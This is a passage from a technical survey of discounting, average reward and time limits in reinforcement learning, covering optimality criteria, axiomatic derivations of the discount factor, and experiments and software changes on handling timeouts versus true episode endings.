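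For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does. It cannot tell them apart, so it must use the same action in both. Action *a* gives a reward of 3 in X and 0 in Y, and action *b* gives 0 in X and 2 in Y. At γ = 0.5, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always *b* | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

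Neither policy is optimal by the usual definition. Choosing at random between the actions does not help, because raising the probability of *a* increases the value from X and lowers the value from Y. Action *a* is better from both states only when γ is above 2/3.

To rank every pair of policies, the designer has to turn each policy's values into a single number. Naik and colleagues consider an average in which each state counts according to the share of time the policy spends there. If the agent's starting state follows these shares, its state at every later step follows them too, so the expected reward is g at every step. The discounted sum is then g + γg + γ²g + …, or g/(1−γ). It follows that

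(1−γ) × (visit-weighted average of v) = g, for every γ below 1.

In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state, so the two states' values are weighted equally. Always choosing *a* gives an average value of 3 at γ = 0.5, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1.5. At γ = 0.9 the states' values are about 15.8 and 14.2, which average 15, and multiplying by 0.1 again gives 1.5. The result does not depend on γ, and it ranks policies the same way average reward does.

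Naik and colleagues warn against concluding that discounted algorithms maximise average reward whatever their γ. When choosing an action, Q-learning does not account for how that choice changes the share of time the agent spends in each state. In the two-choice problem at γ = 0.5, going left has the higher value from every state. But an agent that goes right spends four steps out of five on the way to the +2 reward, in states with high values. The average of its state values, weighted by how often it visits each state, is therefore twice as high.

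Naik and colleagues do not think that raising γ towards 1 solves the problem. As γ approaches 1, (1−γ)v approaches the average reward g, so maximising the limit is the same as maximising average reward, and discounting adds nothing. An actual algorithm optimises before taking the limit, finding the best policy for one γ and then trying a higher one. This eventually leads to a Blackwell-optimal policy, but the designer doesn't know when γ has passed the threshold, and most algorithms become less stable as γ rises.

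### Where discounting is a proper objective

Naik and colleagues' claim that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem is true of the state-by-state definition, but a designer can also specify where the agent starts and maximise its expected discounted return from there. Dewanto and Gallagher give this as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to raise the return. This objective gives each policy one number, so any two policies can be ranked. In the example with X and Y at γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in X should always choose *a*, and one that starts in Y should always choose *b*.

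*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for this objective. If a task has a time limit and the set of allowed policies is finite, the same policies in that set are best for every γ close enough to 1. The paper applies this result to the length of language models' answers.

Naik and colleagues considered using value from the starting states as the objective, but rejected it for continuing tasks. They argue that it gives too much weight to the early part of an agent's life, and that the agent may never see its starting states again. How serious this is depends on the use. It makes sense to judge a program from its starting states if it handles thousands of short jobs that begin in similar ways, because it returns to those states often. But if a controller runs a data centre for years,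 its policy should not be chosen mainly for how it performs in the first hour.

Dewanto and Gallagher also accept discounting when the discount factor describes a real time preference or a real risk of stopping. In those cases, the designer wants to maximise the discounted return. Suppose the agent can stay for a reward of 2 per step, or spend one step without reward to move and then get 2.1 per step. If the process has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, the expected total reward is 40 for staying and 39.9 for moving. An agent that compared only the rewards per step would move, and would get slightly less in expectation.

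Discounting can also be useful purely as a computational tool. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that one round of Bellman updates shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its size. Repeated updates therefore converge from any starting point, which the basic undiscounted version does not guarantee. Lowering γ also reduces the random variation in policy-gradient estimates but adds a systematic error. Naik and colleagues allow this use of discounting, provided that γ is a tuning parameter and does not define the goal.

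### What average reward leaves out

Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, and Boone and Tuynman call it "often too asymptotic". Using numbers from their example, suppose one policy earns 3 on its first step, another earns 0, and both earn 2 on every later step. Both have an average reward of 2, and they would even if the second policy lost a million on its first step.

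The bias does differ between the policies. It is 1 for the first policy, −2 for the second, and −1,000,002 for a policy that begins with the million-point loss. At γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 201, 198 and −999,802.

Average reward per step is not always enough to identify the Blackwell-optimal policies, even if every policy keeps returning to every state. Dewanto and Gallagher say it is enough in that case, because there are no one-off rewards to overlook. But suppose an agent earns rewards only in state X, and always returns to X one step after leaving it. One policy earns 3 on each step in X and leaves with probability 1/2 each time. Another earns 2.5 and leaves with probability 1/4. Both keep visiting both states and average 2 per step, but the first has a higher discounted value from X at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, the values are 20.7 and 20.4.

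Average reward also depends heavily on which states the agent can reach. For example, suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and has a one-way door to a room that gives none. A policy that never uses the door has an average reward of 1, but a policy that uses it with a probability of one in a million on each step has an average reward of 0, because the agent is certain to leave eventually. At γ = 0.99, the same change lowers the discounted value only from 100 to 99.99. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps in average reward can make methods that improve a policy by small steps inefficient.

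Most theorems about learning from average reward assume there are no such traps. In a *communicating* problem, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A *weakly communicating* problem may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. In a *unichain* problem, each policy has a single group of recurring states, where the agent ends up wherever it started. Checking the unichain condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Theorems about discounted reward need none of these conditions.

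If the task can end, average reward also needs a rule for restarts, because every policy that ends in a zero-reward absorbing state has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher replace the absorbing state with a restart state, from which the agent moves to a new starting state in one step with zero reward. Their conversion requires every policy to end the episode eventually. In two simulated tasks, agents trained on the original and converted versions reached the same performance, which Dewanto and Gallagher take as a sign that the conversion is sound.

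In general, however, restarts can change the goal. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points in a 19-step episode or 6 points in a 5-step episode. The long episode gives more total reward per episode. If each restart takes one step, the long episode earns 10 points every 20 steps, or 0.5 per step, while the short one earns 6 points every 6 steps, or 1 per step, so the short episode gives more reward per step. The better choice depends on whether the designer cares about the result of each attempt or about output over time.

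### Learning without resets or special structure

Work from 2025 and 2026 removes some of these assumptions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for resets when learning omega-regular objectives, which a simple reward function cannot easily express. An omega-regular objective is a rule about an endless sequence of events that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. One example is "keep returning to the charging station for ever".

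Kazemi and colleagues focus on *absolute liveness* rules, which no finite stretch of behaviour can break. For example, a robot that has stayed away from the charging station for a thousand steps can still satisfy a rule that requires visits there. "Never enter the laboratory" is not an absolute liveness rule, because a single visit breaks it. Earlier methods typically used discounted rewards and reset the environment from time to time, an approach poorly suited to rules about endless behaviour.

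Kazemi and colleagues give the task the Markov property by combining the environment's state with the automaton's memory and basing rewards on both. A careless combination can destroy the communicating property. Even if the robot can walk back to any place, the automaton may have entered a memory state it can't leave, so some combined states become unreachable. They construct the rewards and an extended version of the rule so that every combined state remains reachable.

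They prove that average-reward learning then converges without resets or advance knowledge of the environment's probabilities. In a second version, the agent maximises an ordinary average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. They also extend their earlier results from communicating to weakly communicating problems. But these guarantees, like average reward itself, don't account for early failures. A robot that fails a thousand times before it settles into the right routine satisfies an absolute liveness rule as fully as one that never fails.

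Two other results remove conditions on the environment's structure. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound makes it possible to find a policy with the best average reward by solving a discounted problem, regardless of which states the agent can reach, but using the bound requires knowing the size and denominators of the problem's numbers. Gaubert and colleagues had bounded the discount factor needed for each optimality criterion in Veinott's hierarchy, but they had to assume the unichain condition for problems with random transitions. Allamigeon and colleagues prove bounds without that assumption.

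Boone and Tuynman study what an agent can learn when it doesn't initially know the rewards or probabilities. For communicating problems, they give an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero as data accumulate, for every level of the hierarchy up to Blackwell optimality. The algorithm treats policies with nearly equal estimated rates as tied and then compares them by bias, rather than simply picking the policy that looks best in the data.

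It is harder for an algorithm to know when to stop. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can certify its answer in finite time, at any chosen level of confidence, only if the problem has a single *Bellman-optimal* policy. In each state, such a policy takes an action that no other beats on long-run rate or, among actions tied on that rate, on immediate reward and bias. Similar results already existed for environments without randomness, and theirs also covers random transitions. Where the condition fails, as in the example with θ equal to zero, the agent may already have the right policy, but no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ that would make a different policy better.

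## Axioms for preferences over time

Theorems about optimal policies take the objective as given, but economists and engineers tend to disagree about whether the discount factor γ is part of it. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting from two conditions on people's preferences, impatience and stationarity. Impatience means preferring the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards. Stationarity means that preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" for keeping endless sums finite.

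A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, exactly when a particular formula reproduces every choice. If the preferences also determine the formula's discount factor, the discount is part of the goal.

### Deriving a discount from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and has four axioms:

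- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person who satisfies all four chooses as if each outcome had a number, its *utility*, and the aim were to maximise average utility.

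*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) applies these axioms to preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three more. First, preferences must not depend on what a policy would do in situations that can't arise. Second, the value of following one plan for n steps and then switching to another must approach the value of never switching as n grows. Third, under *dynamic consistency*, a person's ranking of two plans for what to do after an action must be the same before the action as just after it.

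Dynamic consistency produces the discount. The utilities before and after the action rank all later plans, and all lotteries over them, in the same order. Two utility scales can do this only if they differ by a constant and a positive multiplier, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following plan Π is therefore

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′, Π).

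The constant R acts as a reward and the multiplier Γ as a discount factor. The axioms allow Γ to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1.

### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis gives an example in which a walker follows a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path, and can step down to the next path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path for ever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Going straight down to the low path is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one. Waiting one step first lowers either value by 10.

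These utilities are reasonable because Pitis's values for R and Γ would suit a walker who wants the largest total reward and might fall at any step, ending the walk. Each step on the high path gives a reward of 25 with a 50% risk of falling, and each step on the low path gives 10 with a 10% risk. The middle path gives no reward and has a 12.5% risk per step. The two steps down give rewards of −2 and −10, each with a 10% risk.

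No reward function on these three states reproduces the utilities with a single γ. Waiting on the middle path delays a descent worth 80, while waiting on the high path delays one worth 70. With a common γ, the same delay reduces the larger amount by more. Each wait must lower utility by 10, so a step along the middle path must have a higher reward than a step along the high path. Staying on the middle path for ever would then be better than staying on the high path for ever, which contradicts their respective utilities of 0 and 50.

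A designer could instead add a fourth state for a fallen walker and include the risks of falling in the transition probabilities. Undiscounted reward would then give the right utilities. This works if the walker can actually fall, but not if the designer just cares less about what happens after a step on the high path.

A fixed γ can still give the right optimal policy. Pitis proves that this works for any γ below 1 if the reward is

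R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × expected U\*(s′),

where U\* is the utility of acting optimally afterwards. The optimal policy's values then match its utilities, but those of other policies may not. At γ = 0.9, the results for a walker who starts on the high path are as follows.

| Policy | Intended utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight down to the low path | 70 | 70 |
| Wait one step, then go down | 60 | 60 |
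| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Step down once and stay on the middle path | −2 | −20 |

The last two policies are in the wrong order at every γ below 1. An agent that never discovers the low path would therefore settle on the middle path, which has the lowest intended utility in the table.

The discount is part of the goal if the reward has to rank all policies correctly. If only the optimal policy matters, the designer can choose γ as part of the solution method, provided they adjust the rewards to suit it. But the formula for those rewards contains U\*, so the designer must have already solved the problem to use it.

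Pitis also shows how a discount factor above 1 can make sense. Suppose Γ is 1.2 for staying on the high path, but half of all attempts to stay end with the walker sliding down to the middle path and then going on to the low one. The utility of always trying to stay satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

which gives 182.5. The utility is finite because each attempt leads to another only half the time, so the multiplier averages 0.6. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein ruled out factors above 1 by requiring bounded utility for every sequence of events, including endless repetition of one action. Pitis considers this too strict because some sequences can't occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move for ever. The survival interpretation of γ doesn't cover this case, since no probability exceeds 1.

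### What each version of γ allows

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals a reward function can express at all. They consider preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries on those histories, without assuming a particular environment. To the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they add *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be one step of experience, and let A and B be two possible futures. In terms of utility, the new axiom requires that

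u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the step but not on the futures. For example, if future A is worth 10, future B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference shrinks from 6 to 3.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

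u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. To derive this formula from the axiom, they take B to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The discount comes from the preferences, and the designer is free to choose only the unit in which to measure reward.

| γ(t) | Goals it allows |
|---|---|
| 1 on every step | Total reward or average reward, where delay costs nothing in itself |
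| One value between 0 and 1 on every step | The usual discounted return |
| 0 on every step | Only the immediate reward |
| 0 on some steps | Episodes, where nothing after such a step counts towards the return |

To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues add up the expected rewards over the first n steps and prefer the policy with the higher total for all large enough n. This method allows for average reward, but Pitis's condition about switching plans rules it out, because following a plan for any finite number of steps doesn't change the long-run average.

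For objectives with a single γ, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a stricter version of the new axiom. Bowling and colleagues point out that even an ordinary discounted episodic task doesn't satisfy the stricter version, because its discount drops to 0 when an episode ends.

### An ending as a discount of zero

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, attaches a discount to each transition from one state to the next. The weight of a later reward is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. In White's example, an agent moves along a row of three states, loses 1 point per step, and finishes by going right from the last state.

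The usual approach is to add an absorbing state after an episode's last state. White instead sends the agent back to the first state and gives that transition a discount of 0. Later rewards then have zero weight, so the return is the same as with an absorbing state, and the agent goes directly into its next episode. This makes ending an episode a form of discounting in which the future loses all its weight, rather than the tenth it loses with a discount of 0.9.

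The discount of 0 has to be assigned to the transition, not to the state it leads to. If every arrival in the first state had a discount of 0, going left from the middle state would also end the episode. The agent would lose 1 point by going left and 2 by going right to the real exit, so the optimal agent would go left.

White demonstrates the effect with a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. The taxi loses 1 point on most steps and a little more for each turn, and the penalty for turning doubles while the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the fewest turns, but then had to make turns at the doubled penalty and scored −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and scored −7.7. When White applied the zero discount to the state of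 being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi kept driving away and coming back. Each time it came back, the discount cut off the penalties for the rest of the journey, so it never delivered the passenger.

A reset at a time limit is a truncation and not an ending, so White's device does not apply to it.

### Plans that change as the date approaches

Discounts can vary from step to step without violating dynamic consistency, but inconsistency can arise when a step's discount depends on how far away the step is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

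Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It gives a reward D days away a weight of 1/(1 + κD), where κ measures impatience. With κ = 0.2, the preference changes when the $100 is five days away.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

With exponential discounting, a person compares 100 with 110γ however far away the payments are. Someone with a daily γ above 0.909 always prefers the $110, and someone with a lower γ always prefers the $100.

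The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent rule if the weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose weights also change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a multiplier α(k) such that

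d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may come to care more or less about the future as a whole, but the relative weights it gives any two future dates must stay the same, or it would reverse its choice between some pair of rewards on those dates. When the weights depend only on delay, each extra day must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

A fixed deadline meets this condition. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 100 and ignores later ones gives steps 98 and 99 equal weight at every earlier time. Its behaviour may change as the deadline approaches, but the best plan included that change from the start. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason.

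A horizon that moves forward with the agent does not meet the condition. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any time, worth n/(n+1) if collected on step n. Suppose the agent considers only the current step and the next. On step 1 it waits for 2/3 instead of taking 1/2, on step 2 it waits for 3/4 instead of taking 2/3, and so on, so it never collects the reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on step 3, and one with a deadline at step 10 collects 10/11 on that step.

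Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious failures seem rare in these programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only small losses.

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan around its own future choices. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take 4 points now, or take 1 point now and choose on the next step between two sequences of rewards, 3 then 0 or 1 then 3. Its current weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the best plan is 1, 1, 3, worth 9. But on the next step its weights for the remaining rewards will be 3 and 1, so it will choose 3 then 0. By its current weights, the resulting sequence of 1, 3, 0 is worth only 5, so it should take the 4 points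 now, worth 8. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a plan the agent will never want to abandon exists under fairly general conditions. There may be several such plans with different rewards, which they consider a reason to use consistent discounting.

### Axioms a designer might reject

Completeness is open to doubt when a goal involves very different values, such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a reward function assumes such values are always comparable.

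A designer who puts safety strictly first would reject continuity, because no gain in speed could make up for even a tiny extra risk of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that dropping continuity and keeping the other four axioms gives a list of rewards ranked by priority. The agent compares policies on the first reward and uses the next one only to break ties.

Independence fails for goals with a budget. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise its earnings while keeping average energy use within a limit. Plan A earns 5 and uses exactly the limit, plan B earns 8 and uses one unit too many, and plan C earns nothing and uses one unit less than the limit. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because both keep to the limit on average and the first earns 4 on average while the second earns 2.5. Bowling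 and colleagues use a similar example and add that such goals make plans inconsistent. Once the coin has selected B, the company would rather switch to A.

Temporal γ-indifference fails when past experience affects what someone wants next. A diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row will want pasta after eating pizza. The designer can restore the axiom by including the last meal in the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead lets preferences depend on the whole history while keeping dynamic consistency.

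Risk aversion can create a similar need for memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the other value the second time, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its state includes the first reward. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that an algorithm should represent attitudes to time and risk separately, because a single discount factor can be too restrictive.

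### From expressing a goal to learning it

A designer who accepts all the axioms still has to find the right reward and discount. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this, but it needs precise answers about which lotteries a person considers equally good. Pitis sees no obvious way to obtain real preferences over combinations of a starting state and an entire policy. Small errors in the discount can also matter, since raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%.

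The theorems don't show that a learner will find the best policy, even with the right reward and discount. Bowling and colleagues distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) also treats what rewards can express as only one question about them, and notes that much of the interest in rewards has come from how well they suit planning and learning algorithms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a formula for agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. The formula allows for mistakes in choosing but still assumes that the agent has the correct values for its actions.

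White's taxi example shows that a goal can be expressible and still hard to learn. A constant discount should in theory have led to the same route as the discount of 0.1 at the pickup, but the differences between good and bad approaches were so small relative to the long sum of penalties that numerical errors led to a worse policy. With several constant discounts, the taxi never got close enough to the passenger to pick them up.

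## Experiments with time limits

A time limit that the agent can't see also makes a goal hard to learn. Suppose training runs stop after 1,000 steps and the agent's observation leaves out the step number. The agent can then receive identical observations with 900 steps left and with one step left, although it can still earn far more reward in the first case. Without the step number, the task lacks the Markov property.

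Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the environment. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, until the action in the last copy moves it to a terminal state. An agent without a clock observes where it is within a copy but not which copy it is in.

Timeouts look random to this agent, but how likely they seem depends on its own policy. If it stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode, one in T of its steps from that state ends in a timeout, so the risk there seems to be 1/T. The risk there seems to be zero if it always leaves immediately. Its value estimates therefore change with its policy, even though the environment stays the same.

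### Two goals and two update rules

The remedy depends on what the time limit is for. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′ with k steps left, the agent moves its estimate towards:

- r, if the episode has ended for any reason, including the time limit
- r + γv(s′, k), otherwise

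If the limit exists only for training, the agent doesn't need to know how much time remains. It should treat a timeout as a truncation and move its value estimate towards r + γv(s′), using r alone only at the task's own terminal states. The researchers call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

A standard agent does not observe the time remaining and assigns zero value to whatever follows a timeout. It therefore moves its estimate for the same state towards r when the episode times out and towards r + γv(s′) when it continues. The resulting average is wrong both for maximising reward within the time limit and for maximising it over an indefinite period.

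In the Last Moment problem, an agent does better if it can observe the time remaining. It starts in state A, where staying earns nothing. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 on every later step. In a 10-step episode without discounting, jumping on the first step returns 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last step returns 1. A time-aware agent can learn to stay for nine steps and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time has to treat every step in A alike, so its best policy is to stay there for a return of 0. Jumping at random doesn't help in episodes of three or more steps, because the losses from early jumps outweigh the gains from late ones. Partial-episode bootstrapping doesn't help either, because it solves the endless version of the task, where the penalties in B outweigh the reward for jumping at any discount factor γ above 0.5.

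### A three-step gridworld

In another test by Pardo and colleagues, an agent starts in a random cell of a grid with two goals. Reaching the top-right corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left corner gives 20. Each move gives −1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends at a goal or after three steps. The researchers trained three tabular Q-learning agents with random actions and γ = 0.99.

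| Agent | Sees the clock | Bootstraps at a timeout | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | Head for the nearest goal, even if there isn't enough time |
| Time-aware | Yes | No | Head for the nearest goal if there is enough time, otherwise stay put |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | No | Yes | Head for the 50-point goal |

The standard agent's values for cells next to the two goals settle at 49 and 19. In cells further away, about a third of its updates occur at the time limit and include no reward from later steps, so such a cell's value is −1 plus two-thirds of γ times the value of its best neighbour. This gives values of 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves from the 50-point goal.

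But an agent can't make four moves in a three-step episode. If the other goal is out of reach too, its best option from that last cell is to stay put, for a return of 0. The standard agent sets out anyway and loses 3 points. Pardo and colleagues describe this as value leaking into cells where the goal is out of reach. Methods that average complete returns instead of bootstrapping avoid the leak, but without a clock they still can't solve problems like Last Moment.

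The standard agent doesn't learn the best policy for an endless task either, because too many of its updates leave out the rewards that would follow a timeout. With bootstrapping at timeouts, a cell seven moves from the 50-point goal is worth about 40, so the agent should head for that goal even if the 20-point goal is one move away.

### Adding a clock to simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains neural networks to choose actions and estimate values. In one task, the agent drives a car stuck in a queue, with an exit nine slots ahead. On each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit.

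With one slot to go, the agent should overtake if it has one step left, but wait first if it has two. With two steps, waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking immediately and trying again if the car hasn't moved succeeds 88%. PPO with a clock learned to take more risks as time ran out. Without a clock, it learned inferior mixtures of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

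In their main experiment, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on the 19 OpenAI Gym control tasks with and without the remaining time as an extra input, using the same ten random seeds for both versions. They report that including the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability, although not on every task.

At γ = 0.99, the standard agent often kept up at first and then stopped improving, for example on two walking tasks. As a walker improves, it falls less and reaches the time limit more often, so states that look alike begin to give different returns.

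The standard agent's performance often collapsed without discounting, because the inconsistency is much larger. If a robot earns 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, its undiscounted return falls steadily from 1,000 to 1 as time runs out. At γ = 0.99, the return stays between 99 and 100 until fewer than 459 steps remain. In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock learned this decline accurately, while the standard agent learned a single average value.

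The clock also changed how the robots moved. With a clock, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end of 300-step episodes, a move the researchers call a "photo finish". Without a clock or discounting, the standard agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. The dive is the right behaviour if the goal is distance within 300 steps, but it leads to a fall, which is a problem if the robot is supposed to keep going.

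### Short training episodes for endless tasks

For tasks without a natural end, Pardo and colleagues removed the wrapper that reported timeouts as endings. They changed PPO to bootstrap whenever a run stopped without reaching a terminal state, a method called partial-episode bootstrapping. They trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in short episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping far outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained on 1,000-step episodes.

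The researchers report that one Hopper, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. But their description of the experiment gives the episode length as 300 steps. With either figure, the robot hopped for thousands of times longer than any training episode.

The benefit also appeared in a task with no terminal state, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts reached far more targets than the standard agent.

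In *experience replay*, an agent stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues also reproduced this finding on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, averaging over 30 random seeds. When they bootstrapped at timeouts, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

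Their explanation is that the places where an agent runs out of time change as it learns, so a large buffer contains many out-of-date timeouts. In this task, the false endings also make bad states look good. A state 30 steps from the goal has an undiscounted value of −30, but an update that treats a timeout there as an ending uses a value of 0 instead.

### Why agents without a clock often do well

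Many agents perform well without seeing the time limit, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as in many Atari games.
- The observation may contain clues about the time, such as how far a robot has travelled.
- The agent may rarely see the same state with different amounts of time left.
- A low discount factor reduces the effect of the confusion.

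An agent that remembers earlier observations, for example through a recurrent neural network, may also be able to work out the time for itself. Pardo and colleagues consider an explicit clock simpler and say it makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

These explanations suggest that mishandled timeouts do the most damage when γ is high, episodes are short and the agent keeps returning to similar states. The comparison of γ = 0.99 with γ = 1 supports the explanation based on discounting, but the experiments did not isolate the other reasons in the same way.

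### How software came to report two kinds of ending

Gym originally used a single signal, *done*, to mark the end of an episode. A separate field recorded whether a time limit had ended it, but many programs didn't use that field. Version 0.26 replaced *done* with two signals, *terminated* and *truncated*, which Gym's successor, Gymnasium, also uses.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the change. The maintainers had found many programs that treated every stop as a true ending, and blamed missing documentation. In July 2022 they checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network). Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents handled both true endings and other stops correctly.

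Google's software returned a discount factor on each step instead of *done*, much like White's assignment of a discount to each transition. The Gym maintainers considered this but decided that the discount belongs to the learning method, not the environment. They also rejected a version of *done* with extra information attached, because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake. The two-signal design forced programmers to update them.

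Correcting a learning program means changing one variable in the target. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect target as r + γ(1 − done)v(s′) and the correct one as r + γ(1 − terminated)v(s′). The guide counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation, because the boundary lies outside the task. The agent therefore bootstraps as if it could have continued, so a designer who wants the robot to respect the boundary has to build that into the task another way.

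### Errors that remain

Even with separate signals, the program may bootstrap from the wrong state. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, points out that by default the simulator returns the state after a reset. A program that bootstraps from that state will value the end of one run using the start of the next. The paper proposes storing the last state before the reset and recalculating its value whenever the program reuses that step, since a stored value goes out of date as the agent learns.

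Algorithms that combine rewards over many steps must also avoid counting one episode's rewards towards the episode before it. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, prevents this at both terminations and truncations.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past their nominal limit until the discounted rewards left out are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, running 459 extra steps keeps the error below 1 in every return calculated from a step before the limit. This avoids relying on a value estimate at the nominal limit, but it lengthens a 1,000-step episode by almost half.

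Recent evidence on which libraries still confuse timeouts with true endings is scattered. *Snapshot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports having to correct "incorrect truncation handling" in the PPO program from CleanRL, a popular library, by using the approach from Stable Baselines3, another library. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five PPO programs on 56 Atari games. Three beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Giving the better programs the same limit of 108,000 frames per episode made their learning curves consistent. This shows that different time limits can distort comparisons between programs, but not how many programs mistake timeouts for true endings.

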